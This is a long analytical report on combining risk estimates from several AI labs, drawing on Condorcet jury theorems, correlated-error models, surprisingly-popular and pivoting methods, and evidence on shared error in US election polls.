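Copying a leader who is much more reliable than the voters can be a good idea. Once copying passes the threshold, a very large jury is as reliable as the leader, and adding voters can't improve on that. If the leader is right 90% of the time, such a jury may still do better than a small group of voters deciding on their own.

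Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, asks when reducing copying is better than recruiting more competent voters, using a version of the model that allows for more than two options and voters of unequal ability. For example, if there are two options, competence is 0.60 and voters copy the leader 10% of the time, his criterion implies that cutting copying to 2.5% does as much good as raising competence to 0.65. The criterion comes from a guaranteed minimum, so the trade-off in an actual vote may differ, and it is most relevant when the leader is wrong. Still, it suggests that finding labs with different blind spots could help as much as finding slightly better ones.

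### Jurors who all see the same evidence

In the opinion-leader model, voters make private judgments that bear directly on the truth, and a large enough jury can outvote a weak leader. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real jurors have no such private access to the truth. They all hear the same testimony, and adding jurors doesn't add testimony. The truth affects jurors' votes only through this shared evidence.

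If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Condorcet's premise of independence rules out this inference, because it means that once you know the truth, the first ten votes do not help you predict the eleventh.

Dietrich and List therefore assume that votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. They also redefine a competent juror as one who is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, whatever the evidence is. The ideal observer interprets the evidence perfectly but doesn't know the truth, and so makes a mistake if, say, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the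 jury grows.

The misleading-evidence example fits this model. Voters agree with the ideal observer 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 80% of the time when it is misleading, so they read the evidence competently in both cases. A larger jury is more likely to agree with the ideal observer, who is wrong one time in five.

You can improve such a jury by improving either the voters or the evidence. If voters were right 80% of the time on sound evidence instead of 70%, five of them would reach 77% accuracy, but the ceiling would stay at 80%. If the evidence were sound 90% of the time instead of 80%, five voters would reach 76% and the ceiling would rise to 90%. With five labs, the two changes help about equally.

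Dietrich and List also show that even a unanimous jury, however large, may be unable to establish guilt, depending on how much certainty "beyond any reasonable doubt" requires. An agreement that labs may take an irreversible step only if it is 99% certain to be safe could have the same problem. More votes would not provide enough certainty if they all rested on evidence that might be misleading.

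Labs run private tests as well as reading public ones, so they aren't quite in this position. Private evidence can outweigh misleading public evidence, unless all the tests share a flaw.

### Large groups that are better but fallible

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that Condorcet's two premises, that votes are independent and that voters are usually right, are defended with different notions of probability. Votes can be treated as independent if you fix the exact evidence and everything else the voters have in common. But that evidence may be misleading, in which case each voter's chance of being right falls below one half. It is plausible that voters are usually right across a wide range of questions, but the evidence they share then varies, which makes their votes correlated.

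People relying on a vote usually can't tell which kind of case they are in. An observer may see that the evidence strongly suggests "safe" and predict that nearly everyone will vote that way. The voters' competence on this question is then close to one if the step is safe and close to zero if it isn't. The observer can't tell which without knowing whether the step is safe, and the vote was supposed to settle that.

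Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2012 theorem rests on two defensible premises. The first is that votes are independent once you fix the problem, which includes both the correct answer and all the common influences on the voters. The second is that competence is the same for every voter but varies from problem to problem, and that it "tends to exceed" one half. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3, and the same holds for every pair of values equally far above and below one half. Under these premises, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, but they don't approach certainty unless competence is always above one half. As groups grow, their accuracy approaches the share of problems on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half.

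The condition on pairs is stricter than one on average competence, and an example shows why. Suppose that half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.49. Average competence is 0.74, but a huge group gets every misleading problem wrong, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy falls slowly as the group grows, with five voters still right 74% of the time and a thousand about 63%, so this particular danger affects electorates rather than a handful of labs.

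The misleading-evidence example doesn't meet the condition either, because a competence of 0.2 occurs one time in five and its mirror image, 0.8, never occurs. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger jury will do better. A larger jury does do better in this case, but the ceiling of 80% still applies.

The theorem also gives voters a reason to talk to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann's version requires votes to be independent only when the problem is held constant, and whatever the voters learn together becomes part of the problem. Without that condition, discussion would threaten independence. With it, discussion helps if it makes the voters more competent on the problem. Labs that compared notes might, for example, discover that a public test was flawed, but they might also persuade each other to trust it. The theorem doesn't show which is more likely.

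### Correlation that fades as the group grows

Large groups can be nearly infallible despite correlated errors if the errors of most pairs of members are only weakly correlated. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) proves this for majority votes, averages and many other rules. His main condition is that the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Under that condition, correlation puts no ceiling on the accuracy of a majority vote and no floor under the variance of an averaged estimate.

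Suppose voters sit around a table and each is influenced only by the two nearest neighbours. Neighbours' errors may be strongly correlated, but among 101 voters, neighbours make up only 2% of the pairs. The average correlation across all pairs is therefore a fiftieth of the correlation between neighbours, and it keeps falling as more voters are added. Pivato shows that the average correlation also falls as the group grows in many realistic social networks, including some in which a few people have very many contacts. Discussion doesn't undermine the result as long as nobody has too much influence.

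He also assumes that votes point to the truth on average. A shared bias strong enough to make most voters wrong would violate this assumption, no matter how weak the correlations are. His result also describes what happens as the number of voters grows without bound, so it has little bearing on five labs. In the misleading-evidence example, the covariance is 0.04 for every pair, whether there are five voters or five million, because everyone sees the same evidence. Labs that read the same papers and use the same benchmarks are presumably more like those voters than like people around a very large table.

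Braha and de Aguiar reached a compatible result by simulation. In their model, voters start with no information of their own and repeatedly adopt or oppose the views of people they meet, some of whom never change their minds. Networks dominated by a few well-connected hubs produced more correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks where people mostly dealt with others nearby.

### Is moderate correlation harmless in a small group?

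There are only a few frontier labs, and the ceiling may matter only for large groups. The misleading-evidence example gives this some support. With three voters, the accuracy figures are identical whether the voters are correlated or independent. Five correlated voters are right 68.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for five independent ones. Even with nine voters, correlation lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

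But the defence depends on the kind and amount of correlation. When voters copy a leader, the correlation is the same, but a majority of five loses four percentage points of accuracy, about half of what voting gains. The amount matters too. In the earlier model, labs' numerical errors have a correlation of 0.5. If those errors follow a normal distribution and each lab has a 60% chance of landing on the right side of the line between safe and unsafe, a majority of five is right 62% of the time and adding more labs never raises that above 64%, so most of the benefit of voting is lost.

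You also can't infer how accurate a larger panel could be from a good result with five labs alone. Someone who saw the majority of five labs be right 68% of the time, and assumed the labs erred independently, would expect 85% from 25 labs and 98% from 101. In the misleading-evidence example, the larger panels would reach only 79% and 80%.

Two five-member juries with the same overall accuracy can differ in how far a particular verdict can be trusted. Five independent voters with a competence of 0.6 are all wrong together 1% of the time. Voters whose errors are correlated because their evidence may mislead them are all wrong nearly 7% of the time. When the independent voters are unanimous, they are right 88% of the time. The correlated voters are right only 67% of the time when unanimous, and 73% of the time when they split four to one. Unanimity is less reliable than a four-to-one split here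 because misleading evidence persuades 80% of the voters, whereas sound evidence persuades only 70%. With other numbers, a unanimous vote could be the more reliable one, but anyone who assumed independence would still trust it too much.

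## Two situations that produce the same reports: why no pooling rule removes a shared bias

No pooling rule, whether averaging, voting or something more sophisticated, can detect the labs' shared optimism and correct for it using only their estimates. Comparing two imaginary situations shows why.

In situation A, the true odds of disaster are 1 to 95, a risk of about 1%, and the labs are unbiased. In situation B, the true odds are 1 to 19, a risk of 5%, but a shared bias divides every lab's estimated odds by five. A fifth of 1/19 is 1/95, so the labs' estimates centre on about 1% in both situations. In both, their random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 log-odds and a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier five-lab example.

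Any five figures the labs might report are therefore just as likely in A as in B, so someone who saw only the figures could not tell which situation they came from.

### The general argument

Lab i reports θ + b + e_i, where θ is the true log-odds, b is the shared bias, and e_i is the lab's random error. In situation A, θ is −1.98 and b is 0. In situation B, θ is −1.28 and b is −0.70. The reports depend on θ and b only through their sum, which is −1.98 in both situations. Statisticians call θ "not identified" because different values of it can produce the same distribution of data. Adding labs gives a more precise estimate of θ + b but doesn't help separate θ from b.

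A pooling rule turns a set of reports into one number, and the same reports always give the same number. (A rule with a random element gives the same spread of numbers.) The two true values are 0.70 apart, so the number's distances from them must add up to at least 0.70. In terms of odds, the two errors are factors that multiply to at least five. A rule that gave the halfway value, a risk of 2.3%, would be wrong by a factor of 2.2 in both situations, and no rule can do better in both.

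The argument also applies to decisions. Suppose the labs have agreed to go ahead only if the risk is below 2%, which makes going ahead right in A and wrong in B. Because both situations produce the same reports, any rule that uses only the reports has the same probability q of sending the labs ahead in each. Its chance of a mistake is 1 − q in A and q in B, and these add up to 100%. For example, a rule that makes the right call 90% of the time in A makes the wrong call 90% of the time in B.

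### Six rules and one set of reports

Imagine that the five labs report risks of 0.35%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.6% and 3%.

| Rule | Result | Error in A (true risk 1%) | Error in B (true risk 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the log-odds | 1.04% | None | 5.0 times too low |
| Median | 1% | Almost none | 5.2 times too low |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 1.04% | None | 5.0 times too low |
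| Average of the raw percentages | 1.33% | 1.3 times too high | 3.9 times too low |
| Highest estimate | 3% | 2.9 times too high | 1.7 times too low |
| Vote on whether the risk is below 2% | Go ahead, 4 to 1 | Right | Wrong |

(The errors are in the odds, and the trimmed mean averages the log-odds of the middle three reports.)

The median and the trimmed mean protect against one lab's extreme estimate, but they don't help when all the labs are off by the same amount. As Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, adding the same amount to every input of a mean, median or trimmed mean moves the output by that amount, so pooling leaves a shared error unchanged. They asked 15 language models to estimate quantities that people can only guess at roughly, and every model overestimated on average. If the biases had been independent,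 combining the models would have shrunk the bias by a factor of 3.87, but it didn't shrink at all.

Taking the highest estimate of risk pushes against optimism, but the size of the correction depends on how many labs there are and how noisy their estimates are. It doesn't depend on how optimistic the labs are, so it matches their shared bias only by luck. With five labs and this much own noise, the highest report lies on average 0.41 above the centre in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.6. That is too much in A and too little in B. It would take about 26 labs for the average offset to cancel a fivefold optimism, and with 100 labs it would overshoot, multiplying the odds by 7.7. If the five labs halved their own noise, the offset would fall to a factor of 1.6.

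Acting on the highest estimate may still be reasonable if a missed disaster would be so much worse than a needless delay that many false alarms are worth accepting. But that is a judgment about how bad each outcome would be, and someone could make it without any view on whether the labs are biased.

### What disagreement measures

How much the labs disagree depends only on differences in their own noise and therefore can't show the full size of their errors. Every report contains the same truth, shared bias and shared noise, so subtracting the group's average from each report removes all three.

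This is why the spread in the earlier five-lab example suggested a typical miss of only 0.16. The actual typical miss is 0.39 in situation A and 0.80 in situation B, but the spread looks the same in both.

Economic forecasters have the same problem. In *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, Lahiri and Sheng (2010) split forecast errors into a common part and an individual part. They showed that the uncertainty of the combined forecast equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability of future shocks that affect them all, and a survey of professional forecasters supported this. Disagreement is therefore a better guide to uncertainty in stable times than in turbulent ones. A persistent bias would add error that neither disagreement nor the variability of shocks includes.

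Wide disagreement proves that some estimates are wrong, since labs that report 0.1% and 10% for the same step can't both be nearly right. Close agreement is much weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate. If the five labs had no noise of their own, they would all report the same figure, but their typical miss in situation B would only fall from 0.80 to 0.78.

Agreement can also increase without any gain in accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of copies of the same model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Three rounds reduced the spread within teams by 93%, but the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question changed by about 1%.

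Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion about votes among language models in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They write that when errors are correlated, no rule based on signals such as agreement or stated confidence can reliably tell a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. Testing laboratories have separate words for agreement and correctness. ISO (1994), the international standards body, uses "precision" for how close results are to each other and "trueness" for how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value.

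### Can a prior on the bias help?

An analyst who suspects that companies play down risks can build that suspicion into a Bayesian calculation and get a higher estimate. This is valid, and probably wise, but the correction comes from the analyst's prior beliefs rather than from the reports. The reports are equally likely in situations A and B, so an analyst who gave the two equal chances before seeing the reports should still do so afterwards.

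When the risk and the bias can each take a full range of values, the reports do change an analyst's beliefs about both, and how the change is split between them depends on how sure the analyst was of each. For example, two analysts might both expect a risk of about 5% and no bias. The first is fairly sure of the risk, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 log-odds, and less sure that the labs are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The second has a standard deviation of 0.6 for the risk and 0.3 for the bias. Both then learn that the five labs' average is 1.04%, which is 0.70 lower in base-10 log-odds than they expected.

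Each analyst attributes the gap of 0.70 partly to the risk, partly to the bias and partly to random error, in proportion to the variance they had assigned to each. The first concludes that the risk is about 4% and that the labs understate the odds by a factor of 2.6. The second concludes that the risk is about 2% and that the labs understate the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Reports from an unlimited number of similar labs would move their estimates to 3.9% and 1.9%, which still differ by a factor of two.

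The first analyst may have good grounds for the prior, such as evidence of how far optimism has distorted estimates in other industries where the true values later became known. That evidence is an outside anchor, which means information about the size of the bias that doesn't come from the pooled estimates. The prior is only as good as that evidence and its relevance to AI labs.

### Known outcomes and disinterested estimators

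The most direct anchor is a record of what happened. ISO (2020) requires an accepted reference value for its method of measuring bias, for example from a sample prepared with a known content, and the standard doesn't apply without one.

Telling a 1% risk from a 5% risk takes a long record. If the labs took many steps like the one in the example, each harmless step would favour situation A over B only slightly, by 99 to 95. Starting from even chances, A would be about twenty times as likely as B after 74 harmless steps in a row. A single disaster would favour B by about five to one.

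Labs could instead answer other questions whose answers somebody already knows. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this with the language models, fitting a simple correction on some questions and testing it on the rest. The correction removed the models' overall bias but not their shared errors on particular questions. For labs, too, a record on easier questions might reveal general optimism without revealing how wrong they are about the step that matters. The labs would also have to be equally optimistic on both kinds of question, and a lab may have no reason to be optimistic about a practice question that nobody will act on.

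An estimator who gains nothing from going ahead could also help distinguish the two situations. Suppose an unbiased outsider is as accurate as a lab and reads the same public evidence. In situation A, the outsider's estimate agrees with the labs' average apart from random error. In situation B, it is higher by 0.70 on average. If the outsider's error includes the same shared noise as the labs', subtracting one estimate from the other cancels that noise and leaves random error with a standard deviation of 0.39, a little over half the 0.70 gap. If the outsider's errors were unrelated to the labs', the standard deviation would be 0.63.

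The correlation that makes averaging less useful also makes a bias easier to measure. An outsider with entirely different evidence does more to improve the average, but one who sees the same evidence as the labs and lacks their incentive is more useful for measuring their bias. Five outsiders of the second kind, each with independent noise, would cut the random error in the difference between their estimates and the labs' to 0.22.

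All of this requires knowing that the outsiders are unbiased, because comparing two groups only reveals the difference between their biases. *Learning Source Biases* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) models a decision-maker who uses familiar sources to learn the biases of unfamiliar ones over many periods. If he is certain about a familiar source's bias and wrong, his predictions stay distorted forever, and the distortion doesn't depend on how many new sources he consults or how good they are. A regulator who was certain that an optimistic lab was unbiased would conclude that an unbiased outsider was overestimating the risk.

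### Answers that are more popular than people predict

A third approach gets more information from the same people by asking each to predict the others' answers as well as give their own. The argument about situations A and B covers only rules that use the estimates alone, so it might not apply to a rule that also uses these predictions.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, begin with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, presumably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, and those who said no also expected most people to say yes. As a result, "no" got more votes than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues choose the answer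 that is more popular than predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

They also prove that votes and confidence levels can't determine the correct answer to such questions, even with unlimited voters who all reason perfectly. Their proof uses the same method as situations A and B. They pair the Philadelphia question with one whose correct answer is yes (whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina) and build a simple model of each.

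| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence that they are right | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence that they are right | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so any rule that used only those would get one of the questions wrong. The predictions differ because the voters know how people would vote whether yes is correct or not. In the Philadelphia model, they know that 95% would vote yes if yes were correct, and 67% if it weren't. They don't know which case they are in, so each predicts a figure in between. The actual yes vote is 67%, below all their predictions, so an observer can infer that yes is wrong. In the Columbia model, the yes vote would be 67% if yes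 were correct and 17% if it weren't, so a vote of 67% is higher than anybody predicted.

The general proof works the same way. A correct answer gets more votes in the real world than it would in a world where it was wrong. People's predictions blend the two vote shares, so on average they underestimate the vote for the correct answer, unless everyone already votes for it. The proof assumes an unlimited number of ideal reasoners, though Prelec and colleagues argue that the rule still works when people make some mistakes. For example, if people can't guess how others will vote and say 50%, the rule only becomes more like an ordinary majority vote.

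They tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 items. Three groups of students and others at MIT and Princeton judged statements about state capitals, and 39 online workers answered trivia questions. Dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant. Gallery staff and graduate students guessed the prices of modern artworks. Across all items, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21% less often than the majority. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. The trivia players mostly predicted votes close to an even split, so their predictions added little information to the votes.

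The artworks are the closest match to labs with a shared bias. Most people know that expensive art is rare, so they hesitate to call an unfamiliar picture expensive. An individual professional had about a 30% chance of correctly pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000. A majority vote of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time, because the voters shared the same caution. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%, which eliminated the bias.

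### Pivoting

Labs would often report numbers rather than votes. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, developed a method for numbers called pivoting. Each person gives their own estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's. The gap between the average estimate and the average guess helps separate what everybody knows from what individuals know privately.

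Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a large crowd with no other expectations estimates that figure. Everyone sees the same ten flips, four of them heads, and each person also sees ten flips of their own. People weight the shared flips and their own equally, so their estimates average 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%, however many people take part.

Now each person guesses the others' average estimate. They know the others have seen the shared flips, and their best guess about the others' private flips is their own estimate of the coin. The guesses therefore average 47.5%, halfway between the shared flips' 40% and the average estimate of 55%. This is 7.5 points below the average estimate, which shows that the shared flips are lowering the estimates. In this model, you find the truth by dividing the gap by the weight people give to private information, here one half, and adding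 the result to the average estimate, which gives 55 + 7.5/0.5 = 70%.

An organiser usually doesn't know that weight. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot adds the gap once, which gives 62.5 here. This is cautious because it would be the full correction only if people had no shared information. *Neutral Pivoting* proposes adding the gap twice. In large crowds that fit the model, this is the largest correction that can't be expected to do worse than the plain average, whatever the weight and however many people have private information.

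Both methods improved on the average in all twelve experiments that *Neutral Pivoting* examined, though not always by a statistically significant amount. These are the typical misses in five of them:

| What people estimated | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, only some people have private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
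| Coins, some people all see the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |

(The coin figures are in percentage points, the food figures in calories and the grocery figures in dollars.)

The improvements are real but mostly small, and larger corrections would usually have been better. In half of the twelve experiments, someone who knew the true answers would have chosen to add the gap more than five times. But nobody could have known that in advance, and adding it five times would have made the estimates worse in other experiments.

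Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped most for coins near 50% and least for coins that almost always or almost never landed heads. People's answers leaned towards 50%, and Palley and Soll suspect that some participants assumed the coins were fair. This suggests the method may help less with a risk of 1%.

### When nobody knows what the others miss

Both methods rely on someone having information that the others lack. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that he sees the crowd's problem less as noise than as unevenly shared evidence, some of it widely known and some confined to small groups. *Neutral Pivoting* calls people with private information "mavens" and those with only shared information "laypeople." Laypeople expect everyone to estimate what they do, so their prediction of others' estimates matches their own estimate. In a crowd of only laypeople, the gap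 between the two is zero and pivoting returns the plain average.

Situation B has the same problem if none of the labs notices the optimism. Each reports about 1% and expects the others to report about 1%, as it would in situation A. Private tests don't necessarily help, because pivoting relies on private information being right on average. If the experimenter had secretly used a different coin for all the demonstration flips, pivoting would have given a good estimate for the wrong coin. Similarly, if every lab reads its own test results too favourably, pivoting corrects for overused public evidence but not for that bias.

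Each lab might consider itself unbiased but think that its rivals divide the odds by five. The labs would then report about 1% on average and guess that the others will report about 0.2%. The minimal pivot adds the gap and arrives at 5%, which is correct in situation B. But labs with the same suspicions in situation A would give the same answers, and the pivot would be five times too high. So the result depends on whether the labs are right about their rivals, and that can't be checked from their reports and guesses.

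A group's majority vote can be wrong even when some of its members have the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but a method that could identify the informed models would be valuable.

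The surprisingly popular rule hasn't turned out to be that method. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried it on five open models, weaker than today's best, and it didn't reliably improve accuracy. On a set of expert-level yes-or-no questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. The rule needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the majority won't. The models lacked such a minority because they were better at predicting each other's answers than at finding the true one. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models judge 871 items of code review. The surprisingly popular rule and its relatives were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, although they gave better-calibrated confidence levels. Liu blames the models' shared training data.

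Unlike language models, labs have a stake in the result. A lab that wanted "safe" to win could predict a low vote for "safe", which would make the actual vote look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the system needs a large pool of respondents. With five labs, a single vote changes the result by 20 percentage points. The system also assumes that respondents start from the same background beliefs, and published data show that people often don't.

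Polling the labs' researchers individually would give many more respondents, and some may know things their employers' official estimates leave out. If 30% of them knew of a flaw in a widely used safety test, they might vote "unsafe" while expecting 80% of their colleagues to vote "safe". The other 70% might vote "safe" and expect 95% to agree. The average prediction for "safe" would be about 90% and the actual vote 70%, so "unsafe" would be surprisingly popular. If nobody knew of the flaw, everyone would vote "safe" and correctly predict that everyone else would too.

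## Election polls: measuring an error that all pollsters share

Before an election, many pollsters estimate the same result, which everyone learns afterwards. This has happened in hundreds of races, so researchers can measure how much of the pollsters' error is shared.

Suppose five polls put a candidate at 51%, 52%, 53%, 54% and 55%, and the candidate then gets 50%. The scatter of the polls around their average of 53% comes from each pollster's own noise. The 3-point gap between the average and the result is mostly error that the polls share, although some of it could be the pollsters' own noise that didn't cancel in the average. You can check whether the gaps average to zero over many races to tell whether the shared part is a standing bias or shared noise.

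### How large the shared error is

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) measured the error that pollsters share, using 4,221 polls of 608 US state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls ended within three weeks of the election. The typical error hardly changed over the last month of a campaign, so voters who changed their minds probably don't explain much of it.

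Across all the races, the errors centred on zero, so the polls had no consistent bias towards either party. But a typical poll missed a candidate's share of the two-party vote by 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error imply. Those margins allow only for sampling error, the chance variation in who is sampled. They should contain the true result for 95% of polls, but did for only 73% of the Senate polls.

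To separate the parts of the error, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues modelled the result p that polls of a race would give on average:

ln(p/(1−p)) = ln(v/(1−v)) + α + βt

Here v is the Republican's actual share of the vote, and α is the error that all polls of the race share on election day. The term βt lets this error drift with the time t before the election. A poll of n people then scatters around p with variance

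p(1−p)/n + τ²

The first term is sampling error, and τ² is extra scatter from such things as differences in pollsters' methods. Each race has its own α, β and τ, but the model treats them as draws from common distributions, which steadies the estimates for races with few polls. On simulated polls with no shared error, the model found only 0.2 points of it. On the real polls, it found much more:

| Race | Typical miss of one poll | Expected from sampling alone | Average size of the shared error | Scatter among polls |
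|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| President, by state | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

(All figures are in percentage points of the two-party vote, and scatter is a standard deviation.)

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues call the shared error "election-level bias" because it affects every poll of a race in the same way. In this report, it counts as shared noise because it changes direction between races and averages about zero.

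These figures also give a rough error correlation, ρ. If the shared errors follow a normal distribution, an average size of 2.1 points means a standard deviation of 2.6. Shared errors then account for 2.6² / (2.6² + 2.8²) of the variance in Senate polls, so ρ is about 0.47. The same calculation gives about 0.53 for governor polls and 0.32 for presidential polls. The value of 0.5 in the five-lab example is therefore realistic for pollsters, who compete with one another and collect their own data.

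### What another dozen polls add

Using the Senate figures, we can calculate how accurate an average of polls would be:

| Senate polls in the average | Typical miss | Typical miss suggested by the scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.98 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 2.75 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 2.69 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 2.63 | 0 |

Averaging 24 polls instead of 12 reduces the typical miss by 0.06 points. Someone who looked only at the scatter among the polls would expect four times as much improvement, and would think the average of 24 was nearly five times as accurate as it is. The 2.63 points are the variance floor, expressed as a standard deviation. The effective number of independent polls is 1.9 for 12 Senate polls and 2.0 for 24.

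National polls show the same thing without any model. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, has set up a task force to review the polls after each recent presidential election. In the latest review, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, measured errors in the gap between the two candidates. An error in this gap is about twice the error in one candidate's share. These are their figures for national polls in the last two weeks of each campaign:

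| Year | Average miss of a single poll | Error of the polls' average |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | +1.4 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 |

(A plus sign means that the polls overstated the Democrat.)

In 2008, the polls missed in both directions, and averaging them removed nearly all of the error. In 2024, 36 firms published 60 national results, and averaging them reduced the error only from 2.6 points to 2.5, because almost all of them overstated the Democrat. Nobody could have known before either election how much of the error averaging would remove.

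### Why pollsters err together

Most people don't answer polls, and people who don't answer one poll tend not to answer others. By 2012, the response rate was about 9%. Suppose a race is tied, but 10% of one candidate's supporters respond and 9% of the other's. Every pollster's raw sample would then show the first candidate about 5 points ahead, however many people the pollster called.

Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the electorate in, say, age and education. Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who answer the poll vote like those who don't answer. Pollsters also have to guess who will vote, and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that these guesses vary little from one poll to the next. A surprise in turnout therefore affects all the polls in much the same way, including polls of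 different races. When the polls of a state's Senate race were too favourable to one party, the polls for governor or president in the same state and year tended to favour that party too much as well, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the errors.

Pollsters might also adjust their results towards one another, which is called herding. Suppose three pollsters get independent results. The first publishes its own, the second moves its result halfway to the first, and the third moves its result halfway to the average of the two already published. The first pollster's result then has a weight of 63% in the average of all three published polls, and that average is only as precise as an average of about 2.2 independent polls. Herding would also make the published polls agree more closely, so their average would seem more precise even though it had become less so.

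In the most competitive states, the scatter among presidential polls fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024, and many people suspected pollsters of herding, or copying one another. The Franklin & Marshall College Poll pointed out that the errors of the 2024 polls in Pennsylvania were much more alike than sampling theory suggests. Pasek and colleagues tested for herding by comparing each poll with other firms' polls from the week before and the week after. A pollster that copies others should be closer to the earlier polls than to the later ones. Only one firm's results showed this pattern.

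They think the polls agreed because pollsters had adopted similar methods, including weighting by how people said they had voted last time. Most people vote for the same party again, so this weighting determines much of the result in advance and leaves less room for chance. When the task force weighted the raw data from various polls to the same demographics and 2020 vote, the spread shrank to about that of the published results. So polls can agree more closely than simple sampling theory predicts even if no pollster copies another. But similar methods can have the same effect on an average as copying does, because a flaw in a shared method affects every poll that uses it.

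### Each correction and the next error

Pollsters learn the result of each election and, after every large miss, look for the cause. In 2016, national polls were fairly accurate, but state polls underestimated Donald Trump, especially in the Upper Midwest. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) found good evidence for two causes. First, about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the last week, and those in Wisconsin favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. If they had been evenly split before, their shift alone would have moved the margin there by about 4 points. Second, people with degrees were more likely both to answer polls and to support Hillary Clinton, and many state pollsters hadn't weighted by education. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) also attributed a sizeable part of that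 year's unusually large shared error to undecided voters.

By 2020, most pollsters had fixed the education problem, but the national polls had their largest error in 40 years. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that 92% of the state polls that described their weighting had accounted for education. Late decisions couldn't explain the error either. Only 4% of respondents in the final state polls named neither main candidate, and voters who decided in the last week split evenly. Trump supporters also didn't seem to be hiding their views from interviewers, because the polls overstated support for Democrats even more in races for senator and governor than in the presidential race. Every way of finding and interviewing people produced an error in the same direction.

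The remaining possible cause was nonresponse. If Republicans who answered polls were more likely to vote for Democrats than Republicans who didn't, a sample with the right number of Republicans would still have overstated support for Democrats. Clinton and colleagues thought that nonresponse caused at least some of the error, but they couldn't establish exactly how without knowing how the people who didn't answer had voted. They had the true result and more than 2,800 polls, which let them measure the shared error but not fully explain it.

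The 2024 polls were better, and the state-level presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. But they overstated support for Democrats for the third presidential election in a row. Pasek and colleagues attributed part of this error to turnout. Most pollsters assumed an electorate like that of 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden. They warned that relying too heavily on past votes could make polls slow to reflect a changing electorate.

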